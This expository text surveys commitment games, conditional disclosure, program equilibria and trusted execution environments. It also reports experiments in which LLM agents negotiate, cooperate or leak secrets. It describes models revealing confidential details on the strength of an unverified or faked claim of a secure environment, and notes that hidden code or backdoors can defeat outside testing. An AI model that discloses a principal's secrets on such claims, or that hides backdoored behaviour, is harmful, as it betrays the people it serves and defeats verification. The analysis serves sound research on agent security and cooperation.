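The target of a threat can refuse to look at the extortionist's certificate, whereas two trading partners both want to check each other's. Refusing to look works less well against a simple automatic device that anyone can understand at a glance. An agent can also bind itself never to pay and prove that it has done so. It should do this before anyone threatens it, because if the extortionist's program is already running and nobody can stop it, both sides suffer the loss when the agent refuses to pay.

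## What conditional disclosure achieves in game theory

The gates in the steel example send their prices only to a gate certified for the same rule. This is conditional disclosure, which means revealing private information only to parties whose strategic commitments meet a stated condition. Economists have worked out that if every proof were perfect and nobody could get around the programs, such arrangements could support almost any deal that each side prefers to being punished, including some very unfair ones.

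### Promises that depend on each other

If two shops each advertise a $500 price and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both adverts, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) use this example in *A commitment folk theorem* to show why conditional promises need care. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma promise "I'll cooperate if you do", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their promises. If one player promises to match the other and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions fits.

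They make each promise depend on the text of the other promise instead of the action it leads to. Each player picks a device from a list, and a fixed table gives both players' actions for every pair of devices. The copy-matching program from the first section is one such device. A player can also decline to make a promise and just choose an action, in which case the other player's device receives only the information that they declined.

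Kalai and colleagues prove that for any finite two-player game, some list of devices allows every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs to arise in equilibrium. A pair is feasible if some combination of actions, possibly chosen at random, produces it on average. It is individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar and much older result about repeated games.

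The proof has to deal with games like this one, in which two players want the same thing:

| | B fights | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **A gives way** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better for each player whatever the other does, so without devices both get 2. Taking turns would average 5 each, but they play only once, so they need a fair random choice that neither can rig. Each device specifies the proposed deal and a random number between 0 and 1. The players add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If it is below 0.5, A fights and B gives way, and otherwise they do the reverse. As long as B's number is random, A can't improve its odds by choosing a particular number. If the devices specify different deals, both players fight. If the players could only randomize independently, the best equal result would be 3⅛ each, with each player fighting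 with probability 5/8.

The theorem also covers unequal outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, one equilibrium has both agents cooperating a third of the time and A cooperating alone otherwise. A then averages 1 and B averages 4.33. A gains nothing by refusing, because B's device would then defect and A would still get only 1. The devices can enforce a deal, but they don't help the parties choose one. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the parties could use cheap talk for that, as buyers and sellers do before they sign a contract.

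### Deals between players with secrets

Most of that paper assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, but one example shows what can change when they don't. A treasure lies in one of three places with equal probability. Player 1 lives at the first place and player 2 at the second, and each knows whether the treasure is where they live. They can't talk, and digging takes two people. Without devices, they can succeed at most two times in three.

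Each player now has two devices. The stubborn device keeps the player at home. The flexible device sends the player to the other's home if the other chose the stubborn device, and to the third place if both chose the flexible one. If each player chooses the stubborn device exactly when the treasure is at their own home, they always meet at the treasure, because each player's choice of device reveals the private information the other needs.

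Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, extended the result to games in which each player has private information, its type. She found that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that meet three conditions:

- Feasible: the players have a joint plan, depending on their types and perhaps on a shared random signal, that produces these payoffs.
- Interim individually rational: for each player j, the others have a punishment that makes j no better off than the deal does, whatever j's type is.
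- Incentive compatible: nobody gains by claiming to have a different type.

In symbols, the second condition is

x_j(t_j) ≥ max over a_j of E[u_j(t, a_j, τ(t₋ⱼ))]

Here x_j(t_j) is what the deal gives player j when its type is t_j, and a_j is any action j might take instead. The others' types are t₋ⱼ, their punishment is τ, and E is the average over everything j doesn't know. "Interim" means that j knows its own type but not the others'. The punishment may depend on the punishers' types but not on j's.

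The third condition rules out many good deals. Suppose a buyer values a machine at either £100 or £60, and the parties want a price of £80 in the first case and £50 in the second. A buyer who values it at £100 would claim to value it at £60 and save £30, so the deal isn't incentive compatible.

DiGiovanni and Clifton remove this condition by letting devices disclose types as well as choose actions. Disclosure in their model is verifiable, so a player can hide its type but can't fake another. By their folk theorem, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational.

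The proof that the players can reach any such payoff goes as follows:

1. The players agree on a plan that produces the payoffs. Each submits a device that discloses its type to every player who submitted the agreed device, and to nobody else.
2. If all the devices are the agreed ones, everyone learns everyone's type, and the devices carry out the plan.
3. If player j submits a different device, the others still disclose to one another but not to j. They now know enough to carry out the punishment τ, and j doesn't know their types.
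4. By the second condition, j then gets no more than the deal would have given it. Nobody gains by changing device, so the agreed devices are an equilibrium.

Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player a lower payoff than the second condition requires. If it did, some type of player j could gain by submitting a device that ignores the others and plays its best action.

The theorem no longer requires incentive compatibility, because a player can now cheat only by submitting a different device. In Forges's setting, a player could keep the agreed device and misreport its type. Here the buyer who values the machine at £100 can't prove a value of £60, and if it withholds the proof, the seller's device treats it as having broken the deal. The theorem therefore needs a way to verify the private information itself, which may be hard to find for a buyer's valuation. A signed instruction from the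 principal could show an agent's price limit, but the principal could have signed a false one.

### Contracts that reveal too much

Peters and Szentes (2012) studied contracts that refer to one another and can reveal their owners' types in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, before DiGiovanni and Clifton's work. They found that these contracts support fewer outcomes than a central mediator could arrange, because the contracts are public and even a player who breaks the deal sees the others' private information.

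In an example from an earlier version of the paper, by Peters and Szentes (2009), A has one of two equally likely types and B has none. A chooses up or down and B chooses left or right. These are B's payoffs:

| | Type 1, left | Type 1, right | Type 2, left | Type 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays up** | 3 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| **A plays down** | 4 | −1 | 4 | 3 |

The players want to play up and left when A is type 1, and down and right when A is type 2, which would give each a payoff of 3. B has to know A's type to know which move to make, and it learns the type from A's contract.

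But B could offer a contract that leaves B's action open, read A's contract, and then choose. If A is type 1, A's best defence is to play up with probability 5/6, and B still gets 19/6, or about 3.17. If A is type 2, A's best defence is to play up with probability 1/6, and B gets the same payoff. B therefore does better by breaking the deal, so the deal isn't an equilibrium.

With conditional disclosure, A's device reveals A's type only to the agreed device. If B submits anything else, A hides its type and plays down if it is type 1 and up if it is type 2. Whether B then goes left or right, it gets 4 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 1.5, so B now prefers to keep the deal.

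Public contracts do less harm when a player's payoff doesn't depend on the others' types and the types are independent of each other. For example, a buyer who learns a rival's budget doesn't value the goods any differently. Peters and Szentes prove that in such cases public contracts can achieve everything a mediator could, because the punishment is just as severe when its target knows the punishers' types.

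### When silence counts as evidence

Conditional disclosure would be unnecessary if everyone disclosed anyway, and sometimes they do. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described this effect, which economists call unravelling. For example, ten agents might offer services worth £10, £20 and so on up to £100. Each can prove its value at no cost, and customers pay a silent agent the average value of all the silent ones.

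If nobody proved anything, every agent would earn £55. The £100 agent therefore proves its value. The remaining agents are then worth £50 on average, so the £90 agent proves its value too. This continues until only the £10 agent is silent, and customers know it is worth £10.

An agent may have the right to keep a fact secret, but if agents with favorable facts can easily prove them, others will infer from its silence that its own fact is unfavorable. For example, a buyer with a low price ceiling would like to prove it, so sellers will suspect that a buyer who refuses has a high one. A law that lets agents refuse to answer wouldn't prevent this inference. A principal who wants to keep its ceiling private is better off in a market where nobody can prove a ceiling.

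One reason unravelling can stop early is the cost of proof. If each proof costs £12, the £40 agent still discloses, because it keeps £28 and silence would earn it £25. The £30 agent would keep only £18, while silence earns it £20, so the three cheapest agents stay silent. If proofs were cheaper, fewer agents would stay silent. Another reason is doubt about whether an agent can prove anything, since an agent that doesn't run on trusted hardware has an innocent reason for providing no attestation.

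Unravelling can also stop because the information is dangerous to reveal. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) cites a theorem by Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet that can be pictured with arrows from each type to every type it would like to be mistaken for. If the arrows never form a loop, everyone discloses. The ten agents form no loop, since each wants to look more valuable than it is. But a country whose weak point is in the north would like its enemy to think it is in the south, and vice versa, which forms a loop.

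### Two countries and a weak point

This problem appears in the territorial dispute from the first section, where a strong country keeps inspectors out because they would find its weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted the example from work by Slantchev and Tarar. Adding numbers to the example shows what each kind of proof would change.

The territory is worth 1. Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 1 thinks there is a 0.3 chance that country 2's army is strong. Country 1 makes one offer, and if country 2 refuses, they fight.

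A strong country 2 expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from war, so it accepts 0.7 or more. A weak one expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Country 1 has two sensible offers:

- If it offers 0.7, country 2 always accepts and country 1 keeps 0.3.
- If it offers 0.3, a weak country 2 accepts and country 1 keeps 0.7. A strong one fights, which leaves country 1 with 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. On average country 1 gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52.

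Country 1 makes the low offer, and the countries go to war whenever country 2 is strong. Country 1 would make the high offer only if it thought the chance of a strong army was above two-thirds.

Now suppose country 2 can admit inspectors, who will see both its strength and its weak point. If country 1 launches a sneak attack on the weak point, it gains 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.2, but if it attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.2 itself. Without an inspection, country 1 would have to guess and would lose 0.05 on average, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would certainly attack. A strong country 2 would get a better offer of 0.7 by admitting inspectors, but would lose 0.2 of it to the attack. That leaves 0.5, which is less than the 0.7 it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out. A weak country 2 also keeps them out, so country 1 learns nothing from a refusal, and the war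 goes ahead.

If country 2 can prove its strength without revealing anything else, the ordinary unravelling argument applies. A strong country 2 proves its strength, country 1 offers it 0.7, and they avoid war. A zero-knowledge proof could do this if both sides trusted the data behind it. However, country 1 gets all of the benefit, keeping 0.3 instead of 0.1. Country 2 gets 0.7 with or without the proof, so it has little reason to put effort into producing one.

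With conditional disclosure, country 2 can reveal everything and get something in return. Its device admits the inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself not to attack and to offer 0.75 to a strong army and 0.3 to a weak one. The results when country 2 is strong are:

| What country 2 can do | Country 2 gets | Country 1 gets | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove nothing | 0.7 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Admit inspectors unconditionally | 0.7, because it refuses | 0.1 | Yes |
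| Prove its strength alone | 0.7 | 0.3 | No |
| Disclose everything on conditions | 0.75 | 0.25 | No |

Before it knows country 2's strength, country 1 expects 0.565 from the conditional deal, which is also better than 0.52. A weak country 2 would claim to be strong to get 0.75 instead of 0.3, so the deal isn't incentive compatible and works only because the inspectors can check that claim.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, country 2's share equals its chance of winning, so it gets 0.8 if strong and 0.4 if weak. Country 1 would then expect 0.48, less than the 0.52 it gets by making the low offer. The deal is still an equilibrium because country 2 can use its device to threaten to fight over any other offer, even when country 2 is weak, and fighting would leave country 1 with 0.38. Under the folk theorem, players can enforce a peaceful deal partly by binding themselves to carry out threats.

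Proving facts separately is simpler when possible, because it doesn't require binding the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect that it will sometimes be impossible, for instance when the only evidence is all of a neural network's weights and nobody can separate the relevant part from the rest.

In other cases players could disclose one harmless fact but have no reason to. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two firms that bid for a prize and pay their bids whether they win or lose. Each firm's valuation of the prize is a random number between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its valuation, and each bids half the square of its valuation. A firm with a valuation of 0.8 bids 0.32, wins 80% of the time, and expects a profit of 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32. If both firms disclosed their valuations and only the one with the higher valuation placed a tiny bid, the same firm would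 expect almost 0.64. Conditional disclosure can support this deal, but whoever collects the bids would consider it collusion.

### A program that ends the circle

The agreed devices in these proofs recognise only exact copies of each other, so they are as fragile as the copy-matching program. A more natural design would have each program run the other and copy what it does, but if each starts by running the other, neither will ever finish.

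Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the loop with one extra line:

> With a small probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do what it does.

When two copies meet, A's program usually runs B's, which usually runs A's again, and so on. Each run cooperates immediately with probability ε. When one does, the program that called it also cooperates, and so does every program above it. The two programs therefore always cooperate. If ε is 0.01, the chain has 100 levels on average.

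The drawback is that an opponent that always defects still receives cooperation 1% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, that opponent would average 1.04 instead of 1, still much less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating.

ε can't be too large, however. Consider a program for B that defects only occasionally. Each defection against a cooperator gains it 2, since it gets 5 instead of 3. But A's program makes its decision by running B's program, and that run is just as likely to produce a defection. When it does, A's program copies it unless it has already cooperated outright, and B loses 3. Occasional defection doesn't pay as long as 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, so ε can be at most one-third. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives a limit of two-thirds for a game in which the temptation to defect is 4 instead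 of 5.

The same note proves that this program also cooperates with DUPOC, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other side will. The argument uses Löb's theorem, by which a proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that the ε-program cooperates with DUPOC.

1. If P is provable, DUPOC will find the proof and cooperate.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, the ε-program does too, because it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC. So P is true.
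3. The proof system can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.
4. DUPOC finds that proof and cooperates, and so does the ε-program.

Two principals can therefore choose quite different designs and still cooperate, if each design responds to what the other program does. The copy-matching program cooperates with neither of these designs.

For agents that run on neural networks, running the other agent's program is probably more realistic than proving something about it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large network will output. But A can't run B's program without access to it, so principals who want to keep their code secret would have to run the programs inside secure hardware or with MPC. A chain of 100 language model runs under MPC would be far too slow. The ε-program makes more sense for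 short decision rules like the gates described earlier.

With three or more players, the simple version can run forever, because each program has to run at least two others, each of which runs at least two more, and the calls multiply faster than they stop. The same happens with two players if each program has to predict both whether the other will disclose its type and what it will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with a shared random signal. All the programs at a given level of simulation read the same random number, so they either all cooperate outright or all carry on simulating. The signal doesn't reveal the level, because a program that could recognise a simulation might cooperate there and defect in the real game.

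In their program, "cooperate" means disclosing one's type and playing one's part in the deal. The program first checks whether the others disclose, and punishes them if they don't. If they do, it usually runs them to see whether they will keep the deal, and occasionally keeps it without checking. A player who breaks the deal can gain from those unchecked cases, but by no more than

δ = u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

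where u is the highest payoff anyone can get in the game. The square arises because the punishment is certain only if the programs carry out their checks at each of the first two levels. With ε = 0.01, (1 − ε)² is 0.9801, and δ comes to about 0.02u. In the prisoner's dilemma, where u is 5, a cheat could gain at most about 0.1.

A smaller ε reduces this gain but lengthens the calculation. The chain is certain to end once two levels in a row cooperate outright. This takes about 10,000 levels on average when ε is 0.01. Since the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of levels, a real agent would have to store and reuse earlier answers. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their framework as an ideal standard and say that today's AI systems are not transparent enough to meet it.

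### How reliable a proof must be

The theorems assume that the players read each other's devices without error. In practice, a proof can be false if somebody has broken the chip or fooled the auditor.

Suppose A thinks B's proof of conditional cooperation is true with probability r, and that B will defect if it is false. If A accepts the proof and cooperates, it gets R = 3 when the proof is true and S = 0 when it is false. If A rejects the proof, both defect and it gets P = 1. Accepting is at least as good when

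rR + (1 − r)S ≥ P, or r ≥ (P − S)/(R − S) = 1/3

A proof that is probably false can therefore be worth accepting, because A has little to lose in this game. The minimum r rises as the possible loss grows relative to the possible gain. If a deal would earn A £2,000 and a betrayal would cost it £100,000, r must be at least 100,000/102,000, or about 98%.

A must also consider how likely the agents offering it proofs are to be honest. If half of them are honest and one forgery in ten succeeds, about 91% of the proofs that pass A's checks are true. If only one in twenty is honest, the figure is 34%, which is barely enough for the prisoner's dilemma and far too low for the larger deal.

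B's incentives also determine how reliable the check must be. If a forged proof passes with probability f, a cheating B gets 5 when it passes and 1 when it fails, for an average of 1 + 4f. An honest B gets 3, so B gains by cheating only if f is more than one half. A check that catches most forgeries is therefore enough to deter them in this game, even without a deposit or other penalty.

There is a subtler problem with imperfect checks, which the economist Kyle Bagwell pointed out in 1995. Firm 1 chooses its output first, and firm 2 observes it and responds:

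| | Firm 2 produces little | Firm 2 produces the normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 produces a lot** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Firm 1 produces the normal amount** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If firm 2 sees firm 1's choice perfectly, firm 1 produces a lot, firm 2 responds by producing little, and firm 1 gets 5. Now suppose firm 2's observation is wrong 1% of the time. If firm 1 were certain to produce a lot, firm 2 would treat any sign of normal output as an error and still produce little. But then firm 1 could produce the normal amount and get 6, so it can't be certain to produce a lot. The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises has both firms producing the normal amount and getting 4, so even a tiny amount of noise seems to remove the whole benefit of moving first.

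Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that this result depends on ignoring equilibria in which the firms randomise. In one of these, firm 1 produces a lot 99% of the time. Firm 2 produces little whenever it sees high output, and 49% of the time when it sees normal output. Neither firm can do better by changing its strategy alone, and firm 1 gets 4.99 on average. As the noise shrinks, this equilibrium approaches the result with perfect observation.

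Bagwell's problem arises because firm 2 can explain away what it sees. An agent bound by the short rule for conditional cooperation cannot do this. If B's proof fails, A's program defects, even if A's principal is sure that B is honest. B therefore always has a reason to supply a valid proof.

This strictness can also make an honest agent lose a deal because of a technical fault. The parties could allow a second attempt, but a forger would get one too. If each forgery has a 30% chance of passing, two attempts give the forger a 51% chance of success, which is just enough to make cheating worthwhile.

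## Models and experiments with AI agents: negotiation and cooperation

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to show it to the buyer, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. Economists call this Arrow's disclosure paradox. A non-disclosure agreement helps only if the inventor can later prove that the buyer used the idea, which is often hard. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that two AI agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which deletes everything if they don't reach a deal. This is a form of conditional disclosure, because the inventor shows the idea only to a program that can't keep it without a deal.

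### Selling an idea inside a TEE

In the model, an invention is worth ω to a buyer who invests in it, where ω is a random number between 0 and 1 that only the seller knows. Without a buyer, the seller can earn only a fraction α₀ of that value.

Suppose first that there is no TEE and the seller reveals the whole invention. The buyer would get ω − P by paying a price P, but ω by taking the invention for free. The buyer would therefore never pay, so the seller reveals nothing. The seller ends up with α₀ω and the buyer with 0.

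With a TEE, the sale has five steps:

1. The seller gives its agent the invention, and the buyer gives its agent a budget.
2. Inside the TEE, the seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent.
3. The agents negotiate a price, and each then accepts or walks away.
4. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller.
5. If either walks away, the TEE deletes the whole session.

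Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents choose the price P that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, (P − α₀ω)(ω − P). This is the Nash bargaining solution, which here splits the gains from the deal equally, so P = θω, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2.

For example, if one unit is £1 million and α₀ is 0.2, then θ is 0.6. An invention worth £500,000 with the buyer's investment would earn the inventor £100,000 without it. The deal creates the other £400,000, which the two sides share equally, so the buyer pays £300,000 and keeps £200,000. Both do better than they would without the TEE, and in the model's only equilibrium the seller's agent reveals everything.

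A zero-knowledge proof of one property is inadequate for a buyer who may not know what to ask. In the paper's example, a buyer who wants a forklift pays for a product after seeing proof that it can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, but the product is an elephant. The proven fact can also be valuable in itself. During the Second World War, proof that one country had achieved a nuclear chain reaction would have helped its rivals even if it revealed nothing about the method.

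The paper is entirely theoretical and assumes a working TEE, but it estimates how valuable a secret several TEEs could protect. In its example, the parties split the secret among five cloud companies so that any three could recover it together. Stephenson and colleagues guess that a plot by three companies would have a 4.4% chance of discovery, and that each would then lose business worth about $7.5 billion. On those figures, stealing a secret worth less than about $1 billion wouldn't pay. But this applies only to thieves with a large business to lose. A buyer who hosts the machine could try a cheap physical attack like DDRop.

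### Mistakes, budgets and acceptance thresholds

The buyer's agent may also get the price wrong. Stephenson and colleagues suppose that it aims for θω but misses by a random amount, equally likely to be too high or too low. The seller's agent rejects anything below θω, so half the deals fail. When the buyer's agent offers too much, a budget limits the loss. In the example, a sensible budget is £600,000, the price of the best possible invention.

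The model then gives these average gains for the buyer, over inventions of every value:

| Largest possible error | Without a budget cap | With a £600,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| £200,000 | £50,000 | £56,000 |
| £400,000 | £0 | £22,000 |
| £600,000 | −£50,000 | £0 |

Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the arrangement tolerates large errors, and the buyer does still gain on average from an agent that can be wrong by £400,000. But even tiny errors reduce the buyer's gain by about half, because the acceptance threshold is strict. An offer of £299,999 for the £500,000 invention fails, which leaves the inventor with £100,000.

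When errors are small, the buyer can avoid this by offering slightly more. If its agent is never wrong by more than £10,000, adding £10,000 to every offer saves all the deals and leaves an average gain of about £190,000. The paper considers such a buffer only for very large errors, where it stops being worthwhile once the seller's share is above half.

### Agents that cannot see where they are running

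A language model does the same calculation on an ordinary server as in a TEE, so it can only infer where it is running from the text it receives. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how models use that text. Ten models each acted as the seller's agent for ten inventions, with a prompt that explained the theory above. A buyer's agent asked for the full technical details. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed every secret detail).

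There were four conditions. The prompt said either that there was no TEE and messages might leak, or that the agent was in a TEE. In two further conditions the prompt claimed a TEE and the agent also had to call a tool that checked the attestation, which reported either success or failure. Bottazzi and Park ran every combination five times, for 2,000 runs in total. These are the average scores for all ten models and for five of them:

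| | "No TEE" | "TEE", no check | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 gave away more than half the details after reading that its messages might leak, although in theory an agent should reveal nothing without a trusted execution environment (TEE) and everything with one. An unsupported claim of security raised the average disclosure score by nearly half. A passed check added little to that average, because seven models revealed more and three revealed less. A failed check made all ten models more cautious.

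The drop in scores for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash after a passed check is strange. At least half of their replies in that condition scored zero, but Bottazzi and Park scored only one reply per run. The models may have reported the successful check and left the technical details for a later message, in which case they were less cautious than the scores suggest.

The experiment used no TEE and no real attestation. The tool returned a prepared message, for instance that the machine used Intel TDX and that the measurement matched. A dishonest host could write the same message, so a model that relies on it is no safer than one that relies on the bare claim. An agent should therefore leave attestation checks to ordinary software, which can verify the signature, the nonce and the measurement exactly. That software can withhold the secret from the model until the check has passed, so nobody can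 get the model to reveal it early.

This prevents leaks, but it doesn't make a cautious model share anything. In an earlier trial, Bottazzi and Park had models negotiate confidentially in the board game Diplomacy and expected more alliances, but the models exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances. A principal who wants full disclosure inside a TEE might do better to have a fixed program hand over the file.

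### Contracts and mediators

Agents also need an arrangement that makes cooperation worthwhile. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such arrangements using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions.

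With no special arrangement, the recent models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Claude contributed every token in the experiment described in the first section, so the instruction to maximise points may have a large effect.

The researchers then added one of these mechanisms:

- Repetition: the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
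- Reputation: players change partners but can see each new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediator: players may let a third party move for them, and its move can depend on who else has done so.
- Contract: players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The scores below are payoffs, not cooperation rates, scaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

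| Mechanism | Average score | After the population adapts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. It works much like the shared wrapper in the section on control of the action.

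A contract could say that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. The defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1 and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 2. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so A no longer has to predict B's choice.

Each model proposed its own mediator or contract, all of them voted, and the winning proposal took effect for the models that accepted it. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case. Mediators scored lower mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator even when a good one was available.

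Contracts can also favour one side. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude was sometimes too generous towards models that defected.

They also prove that every mechanism except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation in the same strong kind of equilibrium, if repeated games are likely enough to continue. The simpler form can support it in a weaker kind of equilibrium. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, as in the folk theorems. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediators work better partly because models can easily work out how these mechanisms change the incentives. A reputation is harder to use, since a player has to interpret a history and guess what it predicts. But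 the experiment covered only one or two versions of each mechanism, so an improved reputation system might do much better.

In CoopEval, the experiment's software enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's move. The models could rely on this, so no agent had to prove anything. Real agents would need something like the gates and deposits described earlier, and would have to check those safeguards themselves. CoopEval's results show that current models can make good use of a guarantee they know is genuine, but Bottazzi and Park's results suggest that models find it harder to recognise one.

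### One number about the other agent

An agent could reveal much less about itself, such as how often its answers match the other agent's. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models that their similarity to the other player was some figure between 0% and 100%, then had them play the prisoner's dilemma once.

Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o chose largely at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. Kundu and colleagues collected only ten decisions for each model and score, so small differences mean little.

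Many of the models reasoned roughly as follows. Suppose B makes the same choice as A with probability b and otherwise defects. With the payoffs above, A expects 2b from cooperating, because it gets 2 if B matches it and 0 if B doesn't. If A defects, B defects either way and A gets 1. Cooperation is better when b is above one half.

This argument is controversial. It holds under evidential decision theory, because A's choice is evidence about B's. It fails under causal decision theory, because A's choice doesn't affect B's and, whatever B does, A gains a point by defecting. Copy-matching programs avoid the dispute, since changing A's program changes B's action. A similarity score doesn't protect A from defection, because B's principal could obtain a high score with one agent and then send another that defects.

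The models' behaviour also hardly changed whether the prompt attributed the score to moral dilemmas, personality tests or science questions. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score supposedly compared random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored those scores, but when the random data matched perfectly, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

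Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers. Scores based on moral dilemmas or personality tests recovered about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. Scores based on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which the models often gave different answers, recovered less than 2%. When each model instead read the other's answers and reasoning on that exam and judged the similarity itself, the models rated themselves as much more alike than their answers were, and the figure rose to 62%.

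The agents never received proof of any score. Two principals could calculate a score inside a TEE without showing each other their models, and use remote attestation to prove that it was calculated correctly. But attestation would not establish that agreement on personality tests predicts what an agent will do when it has a chance to cheat.

### Programs whose behaviour people can prove

Short programs allow much firmer conclusions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls games between programs a natural model of interactions between AI agents, because programs can be transparent to each other in a way people can't.

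*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, the Lean study mentioned earlier, pairs nine programs with each other and with copies of themselves, for a total of 45 pairings. The researchers wrote a proof for each pairing, then built an AI system that turns a description in ordinary language into a Lean theorem and tries to prove it. The system reproved 40 of the 45 results on its own. The study's cooperative equilibria follow from all 45 results together.

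Duclaux and colleagues produced a larger formalisation, with about 159,000 lines of Lean written mostly by AI agents in two months. One of its results settles what happens when DUPOC, which defects unless it can prove that the other side cooperates, meets CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other side defects:

1. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other.
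2. The same swap turns any proof about them into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. Their searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the two programs take opposite actions.
3. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

A principal who chose CUPOD because it sounds friendlier would lose to DUPOC every time.

Duclaux and colleagues then calculated the equilibria among eight programs. In one group of equilibria, both sides always cooperate; in a second, they both cooperate in 11 out of 18 games on average; and in a third, they always defect. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each principal chooses DUPOC at least one time in nine. When the researchers simulated populations in which successful programs spread, every population ended in full cooperation. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved problem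 about the length of proofs. The simulations assumed one answer to it, but under the other, about 96% of populations still cooperated fully.

They also tested how much information about each other the programs need to cooperate. Each program received an imperfect signal about which of the eight it was facing, and cooperated only if it was at least 80% likely to be facing one that it would normally cooperate with. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. With a 50% threshold instead of 80%, full cooperation was possible when the signal removed 14% of the uncertainty. With a 100% threshold, it required full disclosure.

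The proofs in both projects are real, but people and AI systems produced them before play, and the programs don't exchange them. DUPOC's own search would take far too long to run. Both projects also assume that each program has access to the other's code, or a signal about it, and neither uses attestation to show that the other side is running that code.

What an agent reveals matters as well as how much it reveals. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both principals can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, playing through programs is no different from playing the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides then defect. B could publish almost all of its code and still give A no reason to cooperate, if the missing lines decide when to defect. Testing an agent from outside has the same weakness, because tests can miss a hidden backdoor.
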